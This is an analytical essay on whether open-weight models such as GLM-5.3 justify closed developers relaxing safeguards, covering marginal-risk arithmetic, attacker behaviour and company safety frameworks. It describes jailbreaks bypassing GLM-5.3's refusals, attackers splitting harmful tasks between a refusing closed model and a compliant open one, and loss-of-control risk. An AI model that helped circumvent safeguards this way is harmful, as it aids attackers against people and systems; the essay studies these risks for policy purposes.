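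None of this evidence shows how many months open-weight models lag in dangerous biological ability, and AISI warns against inferring the lag from its hacking results. Part of the difficulty is that a computer can automatically confirm that an exploit worked, but checking a biological procedure requires asking a specialist or carrying it out, and nobody should carry out the most dangerous ones.

A closed developer would need better evidence than this to justify relaxing its biological safeguards on the grounds that open models already help with the same questions. A closed model's answer to a dangerous question can still be harmful even if an open model also answers it, because the closed model may be right where the open one is wrong.

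### Nominal and effective floors

Most of these scores come from government institutes and companies with powerful servers and expert staff. They measure the nominal floor, which is the most that the best open model can do for a well-equipped user. The effective floor is what a particular person can get from that model with their own money, equipment and skill. It is higher for an organised criminal group than for a teenager with a laptop.

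**Hardware.** GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up about 753 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in this format on Nvidia's H200 and newer data-centre chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.3's weights alone need six of them. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists at 320 billion parameters, still too many for a gaming computer.

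The floor is lower for people with ordinary equipment. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. By that estimate, someone limited to a home machine could be up to a year behind the best models, compared with about four months for someone who can run the largest open models. The estimate covers general performance, so the delay in hacking could differ.

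**Hosting.** Few users need to own the hardware. They can rent access instead, and AISI's prices show how little this can cost. Hosts can watch for misuse, but Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards or refusals from any provider, including Z.ai, in the Firefox experiments. They had presented the work as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

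**Skill.** The Firefox attacks cost $1,000 each, but only after the team had spent far more on experiments and a working environment. An amateur would struggle with that preparation. A professional group could do it once and reuse it on later versions, so skilled attackers get much closer to the nominal floor.

Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals. Forum talk is weaker evidence than a break-in, and it is hard to tell how much open models have contributed to real attacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 as when AI's hacking risks began to materialise. But a count of disclosed flaws does not show which models attackers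 were using, or whether they needed open ones.

Safeguards do very little to lower the effective floor once the weights are public. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A downloaded copy keeps the training but not the screening or monitoring systems.

The training has gaps even when nobody has tampered with it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of thirty requests for hacking help that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state one. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of those techniques worked against Claude with its safeguards on. CAISI only prompted the model and did not alter it, so a determined user could get at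 least as much help as its results show.

Safeguards also mean that, for deliberate misuse, the capability lag between open and closed models can overstate how much better off an attacker would be with a closed one. CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public gets Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those safeguards on. If the safeguards work, an attacker gets much less from a closed model than its score suggests, but can get nearly all of an open model's ability. GLM-5.3 could be more useful to an attacker than Fable 5 despite scoring almost 24 points lower on ExploitBench.

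## When an equally capable public model makes safeguards redundant

The floor argument depends on the claim that a company's safeguards prevent little harm once people can download an equally capable model. Even when the two models really are equal, this is true of only some kinds of harm.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Let $H$ be the harm people suffer over some period and $B$ the models they can already download. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it:

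$$\text{marginal risk} = E[H \mid \text{release}, B] - E[H \mid \text{no release}, B]$$

Absolute risk is the first term alone. Similarly, the value of safeguards is the risk of releasing a model without them minus the risk of releasing the same model with them.

Suppose 100 people want to use AI to break into company networks. Sixty of them can find and run the best open model, and each has a 0.1 chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 6. A company then offers an equally capable model on its website with no safeguards. Using a website takes no special hardware or skill, so 95 of the 100 can now use at least one of the models, and the expected number of successful attacks rises to 9.5. That total is the absolute risk, and the 3.5 attacks added by the company's model are the marginal risk. Perfect safeguards on the company's model would prevent those 3.5 but not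 the other 6.

If everyone has the same chance of success $p$, and nobody gains by using both models, the calculation reduces to

$$\text{marginal risk} = p\,(n_{\text{either}} - n_{\text{open}})$$

where $n_{\text{open}}$ is the number of people who can use the open model and $n_{\text{either}}$ the number who can use at least one of the two. All of the marginal risk comes from the 35 people who can manage a website but not an open model. If 90 people could run the open model, the marginal risk would fall to 0.5. If all 95 could, it would be zero, and the safeguards would prevent nothing. Equal capability is therefore not enough for the inference. The open model must also reach the same people.

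Its reach tends to grow after release, as the well-resourced groups that Tse and colleagues worry about publish altered versions for everyone else.

A small marginal risk can still be unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An increase of 0.5 in the expected number of successful crimes may be tolerable if the crime is defacing a website, but not if it is releasing a dangerous pathogen.

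### Choosing and measuring the baseline

The answer also depends on what the analyst includes in $B$. The unguarded model in the example adds 9.5 successes compared with a world without AI, but only 3.5 compared with a world that already has the open model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which comparison they used. The baseline in the floor argument is the world with the open model. That is reasonable for a single decision, since no company can recall the open model, but many small increases can add up to a large one.

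OpenAI made this kind of comparison before publishing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports tests of gpt-oss against DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which people could already download. The researchers did not retrain those three models for misuse, as an attacker might, so they may have set the baseline too low and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

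Such tests measure what models can do, not how many people would misuse them or how often those people would succeed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the added risk of open models compared with closed ones as an unanswered question. Even capability can be hard to measure. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. An open model is at least easier to check than a rival's closed one, because a company can download it and run its own tests.

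### What must be true of attackers

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked when a company could lower its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's without increasing misuse. They say at least three conditions must hold. Attackers must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The researchers consider it questionable whether the first two conditions hold, and unlikely that the third does.

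Attackers may not know which model would help them most. Someone with a harmful plan may try the chatbot they have heard of and give up when it refuses. If the company removes the chatbot's safeguards, that person gets help they would not otherwise have found. The forum discussions of GLM-5.2 suggest that professional hackers are better informed. But even people who buy criminal AI tools may not know which model they are using. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an underground service called Xanthorox, whose sellers presented it as an independent model when it relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

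Switching to an open model also takes effort. The largest open models need data-centre hardware, although an attacker can rent access to such a model, and a closed model is often already set up and familiar. Many attackers in the companies' records stayed with closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including those of suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors. One attacker used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks, so someone else was paying for the model. Google found a group based in China using Gemini several days a week for intrusion work, even though Gemini refused to help it build prohibited tools. Lawfare, a publication on security and law, describes a lone hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at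 least 14 companies.

These cases show that safeguards on closed models still affect real attackers, but they are weaker evidence than they look about whether attackers will switch to open models. A company sees only the people who use its own models, not those who have left for a downloaded one. The closed models were also better at hacking than anything downloadable at the time, so the attackers had a good reason to stay. They might have left if an open model had been just as good.

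Anthropic also reports finding none of this misuse on its more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone used a model's outputs to train another. It credits the safeguards for this. But Fable 5 came out only in June, and Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, so attackers had little opportunity to use either.

### Using two models together

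An attacker may do better with two models than with either alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by pairing strong closed models that refused harmful requests with weaker open models that usually complied. The closed model did difficult work that looked innocent, and the open model did the part the closed one would have refused.

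One test measured how often models could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and the open model Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, gained much less, rising from 25% alone to 31% with Claude. The models are now old, and the researchers used Claude 3 Opus to generate the test questions and GPT-4 to judge the answers, so the percentages are a poor guide to attacks today. The increase from 3% to 43% is still good evidence that testers can miss misuse if they examine each model separately.

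Williams and colleagues cite this experiment as a reason to doubt that lowering safeguards is harmless, but it supports them only indirectly. Claude's safeguards were on throughout, and the attacker never had to defeat them, so the experiment does not measure what would happen if Anthropic removed them. It also paired models of very different ability. An attacker would gain less from combining two equally capable models, unless the models had different strengths despite similar overall scores. GLM-5.3, for example, matched Claude Fable 5 on a test of reproducing crashes but trailed it badly on building attacks.

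The gain from combining models can matter more than the hosted model's wider reach. Suppose that, in the example with 100 attackers, using both models raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.15. The 60 people who can use both now account for 9 expected successes, and the 35 who can use only the hosted model still account for 3.5, for a total of 12.5. The marginal risk of the unguarded hosted model rises from 3.5 to 6.5 expected successes. Even if all 95 people with access to the hosted model could also run the open one, the hosted model would add 4.75 expected successes.

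Real attackers combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. This is weak evidence that combining models makes attackers more capable, since they may do so only because some models are cheaper or because one account has stopped working.

### Accidents

People harmed by accident were not looking for a harmful model, so they do not switch to another when theirs is safe.

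Expected accidental harm is roughly the number of users multiplied by the rate of harm per user. Suppose an open model has 2 million users, and one in a million comes to serious harm each year, which makes two cases. A company's chatbot has 200 million users, and its safeguards keep the rate to one in ten million, or 20 cases. If the company drops those safeguards because the open model has none, and its rate rises to one in a million, it will have 200 cases. The additional 180 are all marginal risk. The total would stay the same only if the less careful chatbot exposed nobody new to the higher risk, for instance because all its users would otherwise have used something equally unsafe.

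Williams and colleagues apply this reasoning to chatbots that worsen users' mental health, and suggest that wider disruption to institutions may also grow with use. Tse and colleagues note that retraining an open model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safety training, and that a developer's fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. These problems are reasons to make open models safer, but they don't make a closed model's accidents less harmful.

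### Misaligned behaviour

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It can cause harm even if everyone using it means well, and each additional system is another opportunity for this to happen. If each of $n$ systems independently has a probability $q$ of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Williams and colleagues suppose there is a 1% chance that people lose control of a model. With two such models, the chance of losing control of at least one is 1.99%, and with ten it is 9.6%. The models might also make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

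The floor argument nearly reverses when the risk comes from the closed model's own failures. A would-be hacker can use an open model instead of the closed one, but the open model's failures do not replace the closed model's. A company that stops monitoring its own AI agents adds their risk to whatever risk the open model already poses.

Developers' individual risks don't simply add up when the probabilities are high. *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that each new developer adds another chance of catastrophe. A commenter replied with an extreme example in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to build one has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4% and a third to 89.3%. The third adds less than three percentage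 points, so it could truthfully call its marginal risk small even though everyone would probably die.

Failures are also unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar methods. If those methods are unsafe, all the systems may fail, and adding another changes little. The essay concedes both points but adds that more developers may increase competition and risk-taking. Adding the probabilities therefore works best for small, separate failures and overstates the effect of one more developer when a single shared flaw would be fatal.

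It is also harder to find a baseline for these risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers marginal risk more suitable for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, than for new ones, such as rogue AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how often a harm would occur without language models and then what the models add, but acknowledges that loss of control has no such starting point.

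### Why the inference is often right

For deliberate misuse, the conditions set by Williams and colleagues may be stricter than a sensible policy needs. If a few would-be misusers don't know about the public model or wouldn't switch to it, a company that drops its safeguards adds only a small risk, which it could reasonably accept if the safeguards were expensive.

Motivated attackers look for more permissive models. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uncovered a hacking campaign in which the attacker tried OpenAI's tools, met refusals and relied mainly on DeepSeek through its hosted API. Downloaded models would be even more permissive. According to Lawfare, open-weight models already speed up expert hackers' work, but they cannot yet run a whole campaign on request.

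The people whom safeguards stop may also be the least dangerous. In the worked example, everyone had the same 0.1 chance of success, but someone who cannot get an open model running is probably a worse hacker than someone who can. If the 35 people who depend on the hosted model each had a 0.02 chance, the marginal risk would be 0.7 instead of 3.5. This reasoning applies better to hacking than to biology, where much of the concern is that a model could help people with little training.

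Other defences also reduce the benefit of safeguards. AI Frontiers' commentary lists several that work no matter which model the attacker used: banks can block payments, security companies can fix software flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. If such measures cut the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.01, the marginal risk in the original example falls to 0.35.

Safeguards also burden people with legitimate purposes. F5's *Chinese open weight AI models* explains that stronger safeguards can get in the way of security work, which makes open models attractive to defenders as well as criminals. A refusal that sends both groups to the same open model achieves very little. Kapoor and colleagues also mention researchers who needed a model without filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech.

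Other fields also compare risks with a baseline. European transport regulators use a rule known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing practice. In biosecurity, one more laboratory working on a virus that several already hold may add relatively little risk. Williams and colleagues accept these precedents but question how far they extend. GAMAB sets a minimum standard for new systems, whereas an AI company might use the least careful model available as a reason to do less. Biosecurity laboratories also work under strict regulation. *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused by the existence of an equally careless laboratory elsewhere.

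Marginal risk can mislead when several parties together do more than enough to cause a harm. Williams and colleagues borrow an example from liability law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine owner can say that taking precautions alone would have made no difference, yet the worker falls ill because none of them took any. Some courts would hold all five liable.

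If two companies each offer a closed model without safeguards, each can claim that its own marginal risk is zero because the other's model is available. Yet together they could remove the danger. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, even if every developer agrees, so it is a more defensible baseline for measuring marginal risk than a rival's closed model.

### Risks that open weights may reduce

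An analysis that considers only misuse also leaves out harms that open models might prevent. Some people who worry mainly about losing control of AI accept that an open model able to help amateurs make biological weapons would probably lead to many deaths, but think releasing it could still reduce the total danger from AI. They reason that outside safety researchers could retrain the model freely and study its internal workings, and that the public might recognise sooner what AI can do.

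The argument depends on how likely loss of control is and how much outside research would reduce that risk. Somebody who expects governments and companies to handle the problem competently has little reason to accept deaths from misuse in exchange for that research. Open release would also add less if closed developers gave safety researchers similar access. People who find the argument persuasive can still oppose releasing much stronger models, such as ones that could greatly accelerate AI research or copy themselves and keep running without human help.

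Evidence on the other side is thin. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than closed release does. That lack of evidence leaves open whether publication helps.

The argument gives a closed developer no reason to remove safeguards. The research benefits come from access to the weights, and a company that switches off the filters on its hosted model still withholds the weights. It would increase the risk of misuse while giving outside researchers little of what they need.

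### Where safeguards add little

The case for calling safeguards redundant is strongest for deliberate misuse by skilled, well-equipped people who already know about the open model and can run it. The open model must match the closed one on the particular task, and having both must give these people no real advantage over having the open model alone. The case is also safer to rely on when a successful attack would do limited damage, because estimates of people's access and skill are rough and a mistake would do less harm.

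Reproducing software crashes, a task on which GLM-5.3 had caught up with closed models by August 2026, came close to meeting these conditions. A professional criminal group could use GLM-5.3 without much trouble, so a refusal from Claude or GPT would have delayed the group only slightly while obstructing security staff making the same request. Building working attacks did not meet the conditions, because closed models kept their lead there. Help with biological weapons does not meet them either, because it is unknown how much the best open-weight model can help, some potential attackers are amateurs, and one successful attack could kill a great many people.

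A company can also relax one safeguard and keep the rest. An equally capable open model may justify answering more requests about known software flaws, but not weaker checks on medical advice or less supervision of the company's own agents. Monitoring can remain useful even when refusals no longer are. Anthropic gave the authorities and other companies information about some of the attackers it caught, and it could not have detected them in the same way if they had been running a downloaded model.

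## Safety policies that tie safeguards to what rivals release

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, a voluntary document listing the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. Several companies have written frameworks that allow them to relax these safeguards if a rival's model is already available.

OpenAI first decides whether its own model is dangerous, and its policy then lets a rival's model change how many safeguards OpenAI's model needs, while Meta's policy lets a rival's model change whether Meta's own model counts as dangerous.

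### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A "Critical" model could open a new route. OpenAI normally requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. The April 2025 version added a clause that lets it require less, under these conditions:

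1. Another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, without comparable safeguards.
2. OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
3. OpenAI judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
5. OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

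The change can apply only to the capability in question, so a rival's hacking model is no reason to relax biological safeguards.

GLM-5.3 illustrates how the conditions would apply to an open-weight rival. OpenAI rates a model High in hacking if, among other things, it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. GLM-5.3 arguably qualifies, given its successful attacks on Firefox, and OpenAI could confirm this by downloading and testing it. The fifth condition would hardly restrict OpenAI, because almost any working safeguard protects better than those on a downloaded model.

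The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the third condition, which in this case should stop OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards against building attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3. Two models can both be High and still differ widely in capability, so a rival's crossing the threshold does not show that people can already download the capabilities OpenAI is guarding.

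Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows that reading because it covers Critical capability, but it lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, not drop them, and the other conditions still apply.

Rivals' models can also affect a release in a less visible way. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" along with the model's capability and the safeguards themselves. OpenAI attaches none of the five conditions to this step, but it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so an outsider might still learn that a rival's model had influenced the decision.

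Rivals' models have less influence on whether OpenAI calls a model dangerous. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The release of many capable open models would not change that comparison, although it could change how many safeguards OpenAI required.

OpenAI may change or drop the clause. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for hacking, and Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European rules, has no clause about lowering safeguards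 in response to rivals. OpenAI said it would continue to use and develop the older framework alongside it.

### Anthropic's changes since 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained a much narrower exception. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would do so only if AI could help stop that actor, and only after consulting governments. Losing customers to a less careful company would not have qualified as an emergency.

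In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover ordinary rivals. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate.

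This clause was looser than OpenAI's in two ways. Anthropic could act when a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, before the dangerous model existed, and Anthropic did not promise to remain more careful than the rival. The clause was still in the policy in May 2025.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for industry-wide action. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for more powerful models. Its example was RAND's strictest proposed security standard, meant to keep the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. RAND, a research organisation, had itself called that standard "currently not possible".

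Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The 2024 clause let Anthropic depart from a commitment when a rival was careless. Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026, so it no longer needs the exception.

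Some of Anthropic's safeguards now depend less on what the best open-weight models can do. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its filters, access controls and jailbreak testing at least as strong as they are now, whatever competitors do. An open model that gave the same help would therefore not be a reason to relax them. The policy has no comparable threshold for hacking, the field in which researchers have best measured the capabilities of open-weight models.

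An appendix adds three commitments that do depend on competitors. Two of them concern models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
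- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The old clause allowed Anthropic to do less when a rival was careless, while the new commitments can require it to do more when rivals are careful. But a single open-weight developer could keep the second commitment from taking effect, because it applies only if *all* the relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety. A developer that published a highly capable model's weights would struggle to make that case for misuse, since users could remove the safeguards. The first commitment depends on the meaning of "soon",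 which Anthropic does not define. If open models stay four to eight months behind, Anthropic could reasonably argue either that it had a significant lead or that a competitor would soon catch up.

Anthropic has also made it harder to rely on marginal risk unnoticed. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and partly justifies going ahead by what rivals are doing, it must explain in a published risk report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

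### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a comparison with other public models to the company's release decisions. According to the framework, the marginal risk of releasing a model is probably low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

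Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April and still the latest version the company listed in July, keeps this reasoning for misuse. The company weighs the comparison with rivals alongside how well its own safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Unlike OpenAI's policy, the framework attaches no separate conditions to the comparison.

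For risks from misaligned models and automated AI research, Google does not count other companies' models among the factors that can make a release acceptable. That is consistent, since other companies' failures do not replace Google's own. In both areas, Google does allow comparisons with other companies' models when it decides how well to protect a model's weights from theft.

The other three companies build the comparison into their test for danger. Williams and colleagues collected the wording in force in October 2025. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and counted a model as critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without it. Read literally, this would mean no model was critical if an equally useful one was free to download. Meta did not explain how it would apply the test.

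Microsoft measured how much a model added to the tools and information already available, to help decide whether the model had a dangerous capability and at what level. Of the three companies, only Microsoft names open-weight models in the quoted wording. Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Existing tools could include open-weight models, but Amazon did not say so.

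A moving baseline matters more in a test for danger than in a rule about safeguards. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards under its clause, it still classifies the model as High and has to explain the change. A company using Meta's or Microsoft's test could conclude that a model had never crossed the threshold, so it would have no exception to announce.

### What the EU's code of practice allows

Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code applies the floor argument most clearly to theft. Commitment 6 requires companies to protect the weights of their most powerful models, but exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. A thief would gain little from stealing an exempt model because a more capable one is freely available.

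This exemption is a much safer use of the argument than relaxing filters on a popular chatbot. Anyone skilled enough to steal weights from a well-defended company could certainly download an open model. The exemption also applies only if the protected model is worse than the best open-weight model, not roughly equal to it.

The code is less clear about safeguards on a model's use. To Williams and colleagues, it seems to permit comparison with open models for security, but they could not tell whether it does for safety. Their uncertainty carries some weight because one of them was a vice-chair in the code's drafting.

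A separate rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model mainly saves companies from repeating work. OpenAI, for example, cites it as a reason not to update a model's safety report at the regular six-month review. A company must have good grounds to consider the reference model's risks acceptable, so a powerful open model without effective safeguards would be a poor reference.

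### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

OpenAI used similar reasoning when it published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, though it did not need the marginal-risk clause. Under its framework, releasing a model's weights can require new tests, which should account for what attackers could do by retraining the model.

The researchers therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology and hacking. In biology, it practised tasks related to creating a threat, with access to a web browser. In hacking, it practised capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They did this "malicious fine-tuning" to estimate the worst that a well-equipped attacker could do with the weights.

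*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reported that the retrained gpt-oss did worse in both fields than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the High threshold. Compared with leading open models of the time, the retrained model might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public, but it did not substantially advance that capability. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss.

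OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 to check its absolute capability. The comparison supported the conclusion that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's own threshold, a result OpenAI would have needed even if no other open model had existed. It could not show that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, because o3 came with safeguards that OpenAI controlled and gpt-oss did not. OpenAI assessed the added risk by comparing gpt-oss with other open models.

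The case is therefore better evidence that the method is workable than that the clause is safe. OpenAI had an upper estimate of its model's capabilities, several rival models it could download, and a result below its threshold. A company that wanted to relax safeguards on a model above the threshold would have to rely only on the comparison with rival models, and a mistake could kill many more people.

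### Objections to the clauses

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. A company must establish that a rival's model is dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not add much risk. Competitive pressure encourages two mistakes. The company may overestimate what the rival's model can do if it relies on published scores, and it may underestimate the rival's safeguards because many of them are confidential or invisible from outside.

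OpenAI promises to confirm the facts rigorously but does not explain what would count as confirmation. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its competitor commitments apply, and will have to use its judgement. Companies can reduce the problem by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The objection is also weaker for open models, which have few hidden safeguards to overlook. The third judgement remains difficult even for open models, because it depends on whether attackers know about the open model, can use it and gain nothing from combining it with the closed one.

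Another objection is that one careless developer could lead the whole industry to weaken its safeguards, because each company that lowers its own gives the rest a further reason to follow. Meta's 2025 framework could have started such a chain. Under it, Meta weighed a model's benefits as well as its risks when choosing safeguards for models below its critical threshold. If Meta had cited those benefits to release a capable model with few safeguards, companies that compared themselves with Meta could then have relaxed theirs.

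OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's is meant to prevent this race to the bottom, and it would help against a closed rival. Suppose two companies' safeguards each stop 90% of attempted misuse, and a third company's stop 40%. If the two careful companies followed OpenAI's rule, they could weaken their safeguards to just above 40% but no lower. If the third company had published its weights, and its safeguards stopped almost nobody, the other two could go nearly to zero. So the promise protects least when the rival's weights are open, which is the case the floor argument describes.

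Anthropic relies instead on disclosure and on its commitment to match careful competitors. Disclosure may embarrass a company that lowers its standards without good reason, but it cannot stop one that accepts the embarrassment. The commitment to match does not apply if even one relevant competitor is careless. Google and Anthropic both argue that some measures work only if the whole industry adopts them. This is a reason for regulation, but it does not protect anyone before regulation is in place.

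Standards can also erode slowly. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the risk of some harm by 5% over the existing level, and each calls that increase small. By the end the risk is 63% higher, since $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that does not notice its water heating up, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". The slight increase in biological capability described in the gpt-oss assessment could be a first step of this kind. It was reasonable to accept by itself, but it also became part of the baseline for the next open developer.

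A fixed reference point is the best protection against this. OpenAI measures biological risk against a 2021 baseline, so it cannot redefine a dangerous model as harmless each time rivals improve. Google likewise measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. Anthropic has promised to say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risks from other developers' models. These measures make the accumulated risk visible but do not oblige anyone to reduce it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, criticizes Google for still relying on internal judgement and not saying who can block a deployment.

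Companies have their own reasons to be cautious. A company that recognises a danger, guards against it and later removes the safeguard will find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues also doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

### Whether a company has used its clause

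None of these frameworks records a company lowering its safeguards because of a rival's model, and Williams and colleagues reported no case up to October 2025. The lack of reported cases is some evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, because using it requires a public acknowledgement. It is much weaker evidence about Google, which can give weight to rivals' models in an ordinary release decision without announcing it.

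Anthropic loosened one requirement while its 2024 clause was in force. In May 2025, shortly before it introduced the protections in its ASL-3 security standard, it stopped requiring them to withstand sophisticated insiders. It said these employees added little to the dangers the standard addressed, and did not cite a competitor's weaker security as a reason. When it abandoned the clause in 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

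In the summer of 2026, OpenAI instead strengthened its safeguards for Astra at about the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3. This is consistent with the clause, because Astra appeared to be much more capable than any model people could download, and a rival's weaker model was no reason to relax its safeguards.

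## How downloadable models push down prices

The fourth step of the floor argument is that guarding a capability costs a company sales. The loss depends on what customers would have paid, and an open-weight release can sharply lower that amount.

### From free weights to cheap access

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it. These hosts all offer the same model, so one that charges far more than its costs will lose customers to the others. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the rent for the chips then limits the price, which no single vendor can set. The investment firm a16z counts this competition among hosts as one reason AI prices have fallen.

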